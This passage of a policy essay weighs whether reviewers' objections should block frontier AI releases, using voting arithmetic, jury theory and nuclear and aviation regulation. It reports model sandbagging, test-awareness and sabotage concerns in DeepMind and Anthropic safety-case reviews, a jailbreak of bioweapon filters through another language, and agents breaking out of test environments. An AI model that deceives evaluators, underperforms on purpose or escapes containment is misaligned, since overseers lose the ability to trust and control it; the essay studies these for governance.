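Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for controlled access varied between 7.7 and 32.3 percent, so the comparison is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for choosing a policy.

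### Rivals who do not wait

A law that makes every domestic developer wait can't bind a company in another country. Opponents of blocking argue that foreign competitors would take the customers, the lead in AI development, or both, and that the delay wouldn't prevent the danger.

The last point affects H, which should count only the extra harm that a release causes. Suppose a foreign model already available to the public would enable 80 percent of the same harm. H then falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, and the break-even probability for the hosted model rises from 7.2 to 36 percent. This reduction applies only if the foreign model is good at the specific dangerous task and available to the people who would misuse the hosted one, since a novice can't use a model that a foreign government keeps to itself. Developers also have an interest in saying that someone else would do the same harm,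 and Anthropic's policy requires extra approval for decisions that rely heavily on that argument.

The argument about losing the lead depends mostly on how long blocks last. Gan reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. An 18-day block would take up about 5 percent of that year, and a 180-day block about half.

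Both figures overstate the loss, because the developer can keep training its next model while the native speakers test the current one. It still loses revenue and what it would have learned from customers, and repeated blocks could make investors nervous. Competition is therefore a good reason to limit how long an objection can delay a release, but it does little to justify releasing every model on schedule.

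Continued development also limits what a block can achieve. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a powerful model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one. Blocking a release reduces public exposure to the current model, but the company's staff can still use it and build its successor.

### Which measurements would narrow the dispute

Some of the inputs are easier to measure than they may seem. Developers and reviewers could record how long each objection takes to resolve and use that data instead of guessing T. They could estimate d by giving some customers the new model early and comparing their work with that of customers still using the old one. For p, they would need a record of how often reviewers' objections prove correct.

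Commey proposes that reviewers estimate how soon each group could get an adequate substitute, how much capability the release would add, and how many new people it would enable to do harm. For defenders, reviewers would also measure how quickly the chosen recipients deploy protection and how much of the exposed software those recipients cover. Reviewers would thus test the claim about foreign competitors separately for each capability, since a foreign model might match the new one at finding software flaws but be far behind it in biology.

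Developers could measure part of r with drills. A red team would misuse a live model under realistic conditions while the developer timed how long its staff took to notice and cut off access. If a user could copy a complete set of instructions in an hour but staff took three days to notice, r would be close to zero for that danger, even though the developer controlled the servers.

H is the hardest to measure because nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe. *The Oracle's Gambit* estimates attackers' and defenders' capabilities with a structured elicitation procedure based on language models rather than measuring them directly. Better tests could show how much a model helps a novice, but people would still disagree about how many novices would try and how many would succeed. A tenfold disagreement about H changes the break-even probability tenfold, which can easily exceed all the uncertainty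 that the other measurements have removed.

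## How far a reviewer's objection can be trusted

Blocking deployment over an unresolved objection does more good than harm only if reviewers' objections are right often enough, and nobody has measured how often they are. But outsiders have published several detailed reviews of companies' safety arguments, most of them after the model went on sale. These reviews give some idea of what reviewers object to and how hard it is to tell afterwards whether the objections were right.

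### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues published a review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Together they knew safety engineering, AI governance and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case.

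The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change a safety case's conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic of every step, worked out how a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe because a developer tends to look for evidence that it is safe.

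The reviewers found other problems besides the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital counterexamples. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. DeepMind also hadn't specified whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the tests.

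DeepMind may have had answers to some of the reviewers' objections. The reviewers worked from published documents and saw no internal hazard analysis. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before doing the rest of the work.

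Probably no safety case from that time would have satisfied a strict blocking rule. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes DeepMind's argument as unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model, and attributes its gaps to "the current state of the field". The reviewers also think that behavioural tests of a black-box model alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. No developer could quickly answer that objection, although DeepMind could write the missing definitions in a few days.

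An objection that applies to every model may well be correct, but it doesn't help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Enforcing it would amount to a moratorium on frontier releases until the science improved, and a legislature could pass a moratorium without paying reviewers to examine each model.

### Reviews of models already on sale

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. The most critical is its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

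The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. Five of the 16 employees initially answered something else. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

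METR found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. The review did not decide whether to release the model, which was already on sale when the review began.

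METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed the same pattern. METR had two major disagreements with Anthropic about the same model, arguing that Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence of how much the model could do on its own. METR again accepted the conclusion, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. In October 2025, METR (2025) thought the older Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models. That review accompanied *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which also covered models that Anthropic had already deployed.

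Under a blocking default, METR would not have had the evidence from public use that helped reassure it. It wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have requested much more information about automated research, and rated some issues "critical" if the answers weren't good enough. Opus 4.6 might then have stayed off the market for some time. METR finished its review more than seven weeks after receiving Anthropic's supporting documents.

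METR was right that a survey of 16 people couldn't show what Anthropic used it to show. Yet blocking deployment over that objection would look like a false alarm in hindsight, because nothing terrible happened. Anyone keeping a record of reviewers' accuracy would have to decide whether to count an objection as correct when the evidence was bad or only when the model was. Only a flaw in the model counts in the formula that compares the losses from release and delay.

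Access to the developer made METR less worried about some points and more worried about others. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 percent of them, but that staff had checked those by hand, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which was reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

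OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is one of the few models with a published review that took place before release. Because OpenAI planned to publish the weights, it first tested whether someone could retrain the model to be dangerous. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR had marked six of the 17 as urgent and considered five of those done. The sixth was to define clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

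OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, and OpenAI's model card lists the recommendations it rejected. This wasn't quite an override, because OpenAI had not asked METR whether it should release the model. But a strict blocking default could have delayed the release until OpenAI answered the question about thresholds.

### How many reviewers should have to agree

None of these reviews gives an error rate, so the following rates are invented. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each catches a real flaw 60 percent of the time and raises a false alarm about a sound model 5 percent of the time.

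Assuming five reviewers judge independently, and each objects to 60 percent of flawed models and 5 percent of sound ones, a rule that lets one objection stop a release would stop 99 percent of flawed models (1 − 0.4⁵) but also 22.6 percent of sound ones (1 − 0.95⁵). If at least three reviewers must object, the panel stops 68 percent of flawed models and only 0.12 percent of sound ones.

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 models if one in ten were flawed.

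| Objections needed to stop a release | Flawed models stopped (of 100) | Sound models stopped (of 900) | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 204 | 33% |
| Two | 91 | 20 | 82% |
| Three | 68 | 1 | 98% |
| All five | 8 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

Requiring two objections instead of one prevents about nine-tenths of the false alarms but lets eight more flawed models through. That is a good trade when the flaws are ordinary, but it may be a terrible one if they could kill millions of people.

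In the invented example, one of the five reviewers objects to the English-only tests. At these rates, the four approvals outweigh the objection, and the chance that the model is flawed falls from 10 percent before the review to 4 percent after it. That is below the 7.2 percent threshold at which blocking the hosted model would be worthwhile, but slightly above the 3.6 percent threshold for published weights.

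But this calculation treats the other four reviewers' approval as evidence about the flaw. If none of them considered other languages, their approval isn't evidence about whether the filters work in those languages. If we exclude their approval from the calculation, one objection raises the chance of a flaw from 10 to 57 percent. So anyone inclined to dismiss a lone objection should first ask the other reviewers whether they checked the same thing.

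### Blind spots that reviewers share

Real reviewers aren't independent of one another. They often trained in the same field, and they will all miss a problem in a file that the developer didn't show to any of them.

Shared blind spots can remove nearly all the advantage of letting a single reviewer stop a release. Suppose each of five reviewers catches 60 percent of flaws. If they miss flaws independently and one objection is enough, the panel catches 99 percent. But if 30 percent of flaws are invisible to all five, and each reviewer independently catches about 86 percent of the rest, each still catches 60 percent overall, while the panel catches only 70 percent. Requiring three objections would lower that only to 68 percent.

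Reviewers can also share false alarms. Suppose a confusing document leads all five reviewers to object to 2 percent of sound models, and each wrongly objects to about 3 percent of the rest. A rule requiring three objections then stops 2 percent of sound models instead of 0.12 percent. With the shared blind spots as well, about 79 percent of the models it stops are unsound, instead of 98 percent.

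The problem could be worse if AI systems do the reviewing. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared how AI models and human experts judged individual criticisms in reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of AI models scored between 0.83 and 0.88 for agreement on whether a criticism was significant, while pairs of human experts scored 0.44, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper has no direct evidence on whose standard is better. But if AI reviewers make the same mistakes, adding four more to a panel would catch little that the first one missed.

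Human experts disagree more. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 data analyses by AI agents, with three reviewers for each analysis. Their agreement was only 0.30 on the same scale. Some of that disagreement may come from reviewers noticing different problems, which makes a panel more useful, and some is probably noise.

The same experiment shows a limit of checking an analysis's methods. Analyses of the same data reached opposite conclusions, and both human and AI reviewers found most of them free of major errors. A panel might similarly approve a sound-looking argument that a model is safe, even though an equally sound-looking analysis would have shown that it isn't.

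### When everyone must approve

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of screening projects when every evaluator makes mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project needs approval from two bureaus in turn. If each approves it with probability p, it goes ahead with probability p². In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects can go to a second, so it goes ahead with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p².

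Suppose two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p. A polyarchy, which needs only one approval, is more likely to accept the project than a hierarchy, which needs both. The difference in probability is 2p(1 − p), which is never negative, so a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and also fewer good ones. A rule that lets any reviewer block a release is a hierarchy, because every reviewer has to approve.

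Whether to require one approval or two depends on how many models are flawed and what is at stake. If two reviewers with the error rates above assess 1,000 models, 100 of them flawed, requiring only one approval would release about 86 more sound models and 48 more flawed ones than requiring both. Requiring both is therefore better if a flawed release loses more than 1.8 times what a sound one gains. If only ten of the 1,000 models were flawed, the loss would have to be nearly 20 times the gain. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that a better mix of projects favours a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough.

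Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), covers committees, which can require any level of consensus. It weighs the two kinds of error, accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones, against each other and against the cost of more evaluation. A panel that needs two objections to stop a release is a committee of this kind.

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers report what they find, but research on juries gives a reason to doubt this. One juror can prevent a unanimous conviction, as one reviewer with a veto can prevent a release. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show how this rule can fail to protect innocent defendants. A juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who leans toward innocence may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, the others must have good evidence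 of guilt, and so vote to convict as well. Requiring unanimity can then lead to many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise as the jury grows.

A reviewer with a private doubt could reason that an objection matters only if the other four approve, and that the chance of a flaw is then 4 percent, which may seem too low to justify a block. If all five reasoned this way, nobody would object and silence would stop being evidence of safety. In the stable outcome, reviewers with doubts raise them some of the time.

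The veto becomes less reliable as reviewers worry more about false alarms, because they speak up less often. If they think a 7.2 percent chance of a flaw justifies a block, they speak up about 88 percent of the time and the panel catches 98 percent of flaws. If they require a 36 percent chance, as they might when a foreign model already enables most of the same harm, they speak up only 35 percent of the time and the panel catches 69 percent of flaws.

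Jurors can talk to each other, however, and a jury that can't agree can end in a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) accounts for both and identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule. AI reviewers can also talk to each other, and their objections often lead to more tests, which is more like a mistrial than an acquittal. The strategic problem is therefore less serious for a temporary hold than for a final veto by secret ballot.

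Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the opposite danger in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several scientists have each learned how to make a dangerous pathogen, and each must decide whether publishing would do more good than harm. If they decide separately, the one most optimistic about publication will publish. The group will therefore publish too often, even if all its members have good intentions and reasonable judgement.

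The unilateralist's curse is a reason to give someone a veto over developers, since otherwise the most optimistic company would determine how soon a dangerous ability is released. But if any one reviewer can block a release, the same problem arises among reviewers, because the most pessimistic one decides. Suppose a release would have a net benefit of $2 billion, and five reviewers estimate that benefit with independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2 billion. On average, the lowest estimate will be about $2.3 billion too low, so the most pessimistic reviewer will, more often than not, think the release harmful.

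A mistaken veto is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken publication, because the reviewers can look again next month. That makes the curse less serious for a short hold, but it would still apply to a veto that nobody could overrule.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting alone. A reviewer who followed that advice by keeping quiet would create the problem Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe. The reviewer should instead report the doubt, even if everyone else approves, and leave the release decision to the panel or an independent body.

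Discussion can produce groupthink. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess the important questions individually before seeing the developer's answers or discussing them with each other. If reviewers also wrote down their objections at that stage, a later reader could see who had changed their mind and ask why.

### What a veto would do to reviewers

Giving reviewers the power to block would probably change their error rates, since a reviewer who expects blame for a disaster might object more readily. Suppose that, on a panel of five independent reviewers, the share of flaws each one catches rises from 60 to 70 percent, and the share of sound models each one objects to rises from 5 to 10 percent. If one objection is enough to block, the panel's catch rate rises only from 99.0 to 99.8 percent, while the share of sound models it stops rises from 22.6 to 41 percent. The extra caution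 catches more additional flaws if two or three reviewers must agree, because the panel then misses more flaws to begin with.

Pressure from the developer works in the other direction. In its 2026 reviews, METR rated issues on a scale of minor, significant and critical, and rated none critical. At present little depends on the rating. If a critical issue blocked a release, rating an issue critical rather than significant could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer would have good reason to argue for the milder rating. A reviewer who hoped for continued access might accept it, much as Thiokol's managers gave in to NASA.

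Developers have some control over what reviewers publish. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the research section, although it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR reports that Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to end the general veto. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review, and asked METR to remove a comparison between an early draft and the published paper. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

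METR says that OpenAI's approval process did not change the conclusions of METR's gpt-oss account, and there is no evidence that the process softened any of these reviews. But outsiders have to rely on METR's statement, and a developer would have a stronger motive to use its power over approval if the review could stop a launch.

A developer can also limit what the reviewer may object to. For gpt-oss, OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit makes sense when the aim is to improve tests before a planned release. Under a blocking default, it would exclude the objections that take longest to resolve, which may include the most serious ones. The developer could then claim to have no unresolved objections, having ruled the difficult ones out of scope.

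The choice of reviewer may matter even more. If a developer can keep going to new evaluators until one approves, the evaluators form a polyarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense. At the original rates, a single evaluator approves a flawed model 40 percent of the time. The chance of at least one approval rises to 64 percent with two evaluators and 92 percent with five, even if none of them is dishonest or unusually lenient. Publishing every evaluation a developer starts, including those it abandons, would make these repeated attempts much harder to hide.

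Anthropic's policy makes it somewhat harder for the company to choose a friendly reviewer. Reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with its staff.

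Those rules govern who does a review, but Anthropic must commission one only when a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the Trust had not done so.

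An independent body could measure how accurate reviewers are, which neither paying them from a common fund nor assigning them at random would reveal. It could give them safety cases with planted flaws, mixed with others that experts had checked thoroughly, and record how often they caught the flaws, how often they raised false alarms, and whether they all missed the same flaws. The catch rate would probably be too high, because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but it would still be better than a guess.

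## Which objections should be able to stop a release

Even an accurate reviewer will raise some objections that don't justify delaying a release. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case objected to undefined terms and produced two counterexamples to a central premise. A rule that treated these objections alike would either delay releases over definitions or allow them despite the counterexamples.

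A blocking default or a temporary hold therefore needs a threshold. Lawmakers could base it on how severe the harm could be, what kind of defect the reviewer found, how well the reviewer supports the objection, who the reviewer is, or how hard the release would be to undo. Reviewers or developers could game any of these tests.

### What each test lets through

Under a severity test, an objection can block a release only if the flaw could cause more than a set amount of harm. Complaints about wrong billing codes would never delay a launch. But almost any objection to biological safeguards would qualify, however weak, because a reviewer can usually imagine some path from a small defect to a mass-casualty attack. A developer can also evade the test by splitting one large danger into several that each fall below the limit.

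Another approach is to sort objections by the kind of defect. The English-only objection is about missing evidence, because nobody has run the relevant tests. If someone ran them and the safeguards failed, the objection would rest on a failed test. Other objections are about an invalid inference, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, as in DeepMind's analogy between a model and a human employee. The reviewer and developer may also agree on the evidence and the logic but disagree about how much testing is enough.

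*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws a related distinction between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A failed test rebuts the claim that the safeguards work, while the English-only objection undercuts it. If only rebutting objections could stop a release, developers would have an incentive to avoid tests they might fail. If undercutting objections could stop one too, a reviewer could present a difference of judgement as missing evidence, because there is always another test to request.

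The rule would also have to specify which claim the reviewer must rebut. The CrowdStrike outage was a counterexample to DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires stealth, but it wasn't evidence that Gemini would cause an outage.

A modest test of support would require the reviewer to identify the doubtful claim, explain the problem and say what evidence would settle it. The English-only objection passes this test. A stricter test could require a minimum probability that the flaw is real, such as the 7.2 percent break-even figure for the hosted model. But nobody can check that probability for a single objection, so a reviewer who knew the threshold could claim 8 percent to pass. Requiring a demonstrated failure would prevent this, but it would give developers a reason to limit reviewers' access to the model, since reviewers need that access to demonstrate a failure.

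A release rule also needs to settle standing, meaning who may object. If only reviewers hired by the developer could stop a release, competitors couldn't flood the process with complaints, but the developer would choose who could block it. Such a rule would also have excluded the company that found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. A better rule would let anyone object with a repeatable failed test, since officials can check it by running it again, but let only appointed reviewers object that evidence is missing.

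The threshold could also be lower for releases that are hard to reverse, such as published weights. A developer could get around this by launching a limited preview under the higher threshold and then expanding it in small steps, so officials would need to reapply the test at each expansion.

### How Britain sorts concerns about reactor designs

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has sorted hundreds of concerns about individual reactor designs in its Generic Design Assessment (GDA), which examines a design before anyone builds it in Britain. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) defines a "GDA Issue" as a significant but resolvable concern that the designer must settle before safety-related construction of the reactor's core buildings can begin. An "Assessment Finding" also matters for safety, but the future operator can deal with it during detailed design,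 construction or commissioning.

Under ONR's later guidance, inspectors may carry a concern forward as a finding only if the general case for the design is already sufficient and the remaining evidence has to come later, for instance because it depends on the site or on equipment that hasn't been installed yet. If a shortfall is significant and unacceptable, ONR withholds its acceptance.

In December 2011 ONR gave interim acceptance to the UK EPR, a reactor designed by the French companies EDF and AREVA, with 31 issues outstanding. The companies had to submit a plan for resolving each issue, and ONR asked for changes until it was satisfied that carrying out the plan should resolve the issue. Agreeing on the plans in advance made it harder for inspectors to keep raising their demands. A review panel, rather than the inspector responsible for the topic, had the final say on closing each issue.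 ONR closed the first issue on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December, and accepted the design six days later.

The American company Westinghouse took much longer with its AP1000 reactor, which received interim acceptance in 2011 with 51 issues still open. ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment* (2017) records that Westinghouse paused the process in 2011 and resumed it in 2014. ONR formally closed the first issue in October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017. Those dates overstate how long the technical disputes lasted, because the process was paused for years and ONR didn't formally close an issue until it had approved the final report on it.

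ONR carried forward many more concerns than it required the designers to settle. It recorded about 700 findings for the EPR and 708 for the AP1000, so only about 4 percent of the EPR concerns and 7 percent of the AP1000 concerns could hold up construction. It also recorded 27 "minor shortfalls" for the AP1000, which required no specific action from the operator.

ONR's assessment of the AP1000 took 29,000 days of work, or about 130 years at 220 days a year, while the outside review of Gemini took four person-months. An AI developer that releases a model every few months couldn't wait for an assessment like ONR's, but a regulator could sort concerns the way ONR does without taking as long.

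The findings that ONR carried forward have taken a long time to resolve. Of the roughly 700 for the EPRs at Hinkley Point C, 383 were still open in December 2020, according to ONR's *Outstanding GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2020). ONR's *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024) reports that 255 were still open in September 2024, nearly twelve years after ONR accepted the design. ONR cautions that the total is a poor measure of progress, because in many cases the operator can't produce the final evidence until it has commissioned the equipment.

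ONR ties each finding to a milestone instead of a date. For example, the operator must close some findings before it loads fuel into the reactor. ONR has moved a small number of milestones at the operator's request, so this system also leaves some room for delay. But it gives ONR a further chance to insist on an answer before the plant becomes dangerous.

AI releases usually have no such later milestone, so once a model is public, nothing forces its developer to keep a promise to finish the tests. A regulator could create milestones by dividing the release into stages. For instance, it could allow a launch to twenty English-speaking hospitals while the English-only objection is unresolved, and require an answer before the public launch.

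### Grades that can change

Aviation inspectors in the European Union also grade their findings. A level 1 finding is a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers flights, and the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activity. A company with a less serious, level 2 finding initially gets up to three months to correct the problem. If it doesn't produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, the authority raises the finding to level 1. Refusing to let inspectors in is itself a level 1 finding.

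Auditors who certify companies' management systems under international standards distinguish major nonconformities, which affect whether the system can work as intended, from minor ones. A company must correct a major nonconformity before it gets a certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. Several minor nonconformities on the same subject can together count as a major one.

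AI regulators could borrow the aviation rules on escalation and access. If a developer promised to run the native-speaker tests after a limited launch and then didn't, the objection would become blocking. Regulators would also treat a refusal of access as a serious defect, so that developers wouldn't benefit from denying reviewers the access they need to demonstrate a failure.

### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

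The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the harm must come from a single incident. California uses the definition to decide which risks developers must assess and report, not to stop releases.

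The figure of 50 was a political choice. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the number as more than 100.

Because the threshold applies to single incidents, it excludes some very large harms. If a model helped with 100 separate attacks that each killed five people, it would contribute to 500 deaths without crossing the threshold.

An ordinary software fault can cause enough damage to reach the dollar figure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage cost $2 billion or more in the UK alone. But an AI agent that caused a similar outage by mistake might still not qualify, because SB 53 also limits which causes of harm count. Kodama and Chen list these causes as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks, crimes such as murder or theft that an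 AI system commits on its own, and systems that evade human control.

Anthropic's October draft bill uses the same two figures to determine when a court may block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so it apparently wouldn't cover a model that helped someone build a chemical weapon.

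The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which is more demanding than California's "material".

### Could a reviewer show that a disaster is imminent?

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, expects the bill to be "won or lost" on details such as the meaning of "imminent". SB 53 uses the word only for incidents a developer has already discovered. If such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days. The developer can judge imminence from what has happened, but a reviewer of an unreleased model has to predict what strangers will do with it.

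If "imminent" means about to happen, few objections to an unreleased model could qualify, since the public can't misuse it yet. Even if a judge accepted a looser reading, under which the harm need only follow soon after release, the standard would exclude many serious dangers. Suppose a release would create a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 200 deaths a year, four times the threshold of 50. Yet the chance of an attack in any given month is about 0.17 percent, and few judges would call that imminent.

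Reviewers would have a better chance with the other two causes on the draft's list. If a model broke out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did between May and July, a reviewer could point to something that had already happened. A model that could break into widely used software might also be useful to criminals within hours of its release. For a biological weapon, someone would still have to obtain materials and carry out the work, so even a red team that extracted complete instructions might not prove imminence. The English-only objection would fail on either reading, because nobody knows whether the safeguards have a weakness.

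Congress could avoid the problem by using California's word, "material". Or it could define a risk as imminent if serious harm could begin before anyone could finish the tests needed to settle the objection. In the invented example, the native speakers finish testing 15 days after the planned launch. If the filters were weak in some language, a novice making three requests a day would need about 25 days to get the instructions, but one making twelve a day would need only ten, so a reviewer could argue that the harm might begin before the testing ended. This definition would work best with a separate requirement that objections be supported, because otherwise a reviewer could meet it by proposing very slow tests.

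### Using the safety case's own record of doubts

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used Assurance 2.0, a method that formally records objections as "defeaters". A reviewer attaches each defeater to the claim it challenges. Until someone resolves the defeater, that claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. If the defeater proves correct, the developer must change the argument or the system. If someone refutes it, the claim counts as supported again.

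The developer can also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but only if its risk is not significant. Someone must also check that these minor doubts don't add up to a serious one.

A regulator could use this record as a trigger and forbid release while any defeater was open. The record would show which claim was in dispute and whether anyone had answered the objection. But a reviewer can open a defeater with one sentence saying that something seems wrong, and that leaves the whole conclusion unsupported. Although this is useful in engineering because it forces someone to investigate, it would give every reviewer a veto over the release if it were used as a legal trigger.

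A narrower trigger would ignore doubts that someone had assessed and accepted as minor. But the developer writes the safety case and could classify serious doubts as minor, so an outsider would have to approve downgrading any open objection to a residual doubt.

The share of doubts resolved would be a poor way to decide whether a release can go ahead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that compares the number of resolved defeaters, or doubts about an assurance case, with the total. A developer that had resolved four out of five could add 95 trivial ones, resolve them all and report 99 out of 100, even though the remaining doubt might still be enough to invalidate the case.

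A minimum level of confidence would be hard to meet. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small, seven-component part of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95 percent confident in the overall claim, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component. If an objection lowered confidence in one component to 90 percent, overall confidence would fall to about 86 percent. With 50 components, each would need about 99.9 percent. These figures assume that the components are independent and must all hold. Several separate arguments for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

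A more practical method in the same paper ranks defeaters by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it breaks the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove correct and how much work it would take to resolve. The English-only objection would rank high because it challenges an important claim and three weeks of tests could largely settle it. An objection about hidden motives might threaten the conclusion even more, but nobody can say how much work it would take to resolve. It makes sense for developers to start with the English-only objection, but a regulator shouldn't allow a release merely because an objection is hard to answer.

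### Sorting four versions of the objection

Three variants of the English-only objection show how much the choice of test matters. All four versions concern help with biological weapons.

- In the original, an appointed reviewer objects that the developer tested the safeguards only in English.
- In the "successful attack" variant, a rival company uses another language to get complete instructions from a preview version, and officials can repeat the attack.
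- In the "open weights" variant, the developer plans to publish the weights and cites tests of filters that users could remove. An appointed reviewer objects that the conclusion doesn't follow.
- In the "more languages" variant, the safeguards have held up against native speakers of six languages, but an appointed reviewer wants twelve.

| Test | English-only | Successful attack | Open weights | More languages |
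|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the harm exceed 50 casualties? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kind of defect | Missing evidence | Failed test | Invalid inference | Difference of judgement |
| Support | A specific gap, but no known failure | A repeatable failure | A flaw in the argument that anyone can check | Little reason to think six are too few |
| Does the reviewer have standing, if only appointed reviewers do? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
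| Could the developer undo the release? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Is the risk imminent? | No | Perhaps | Probably not | No |
| Likely grade under ONR's approach | Issue | Issue, or refusal if there is no credible repair | Refusal, unless the developer has another argument | Minor shortfall |

The severity test doesn't distinguish between the four objections. A strict rule on standing would exclude the only one backed by a demonstrated failure, and an imminence requirement would exclude at least two of the others. ONR's approach gives more sensible results. The developer can test other languages before launch, so it has no good reason to carry the English-only objection forward. The request for six more languages needn't delay the release.

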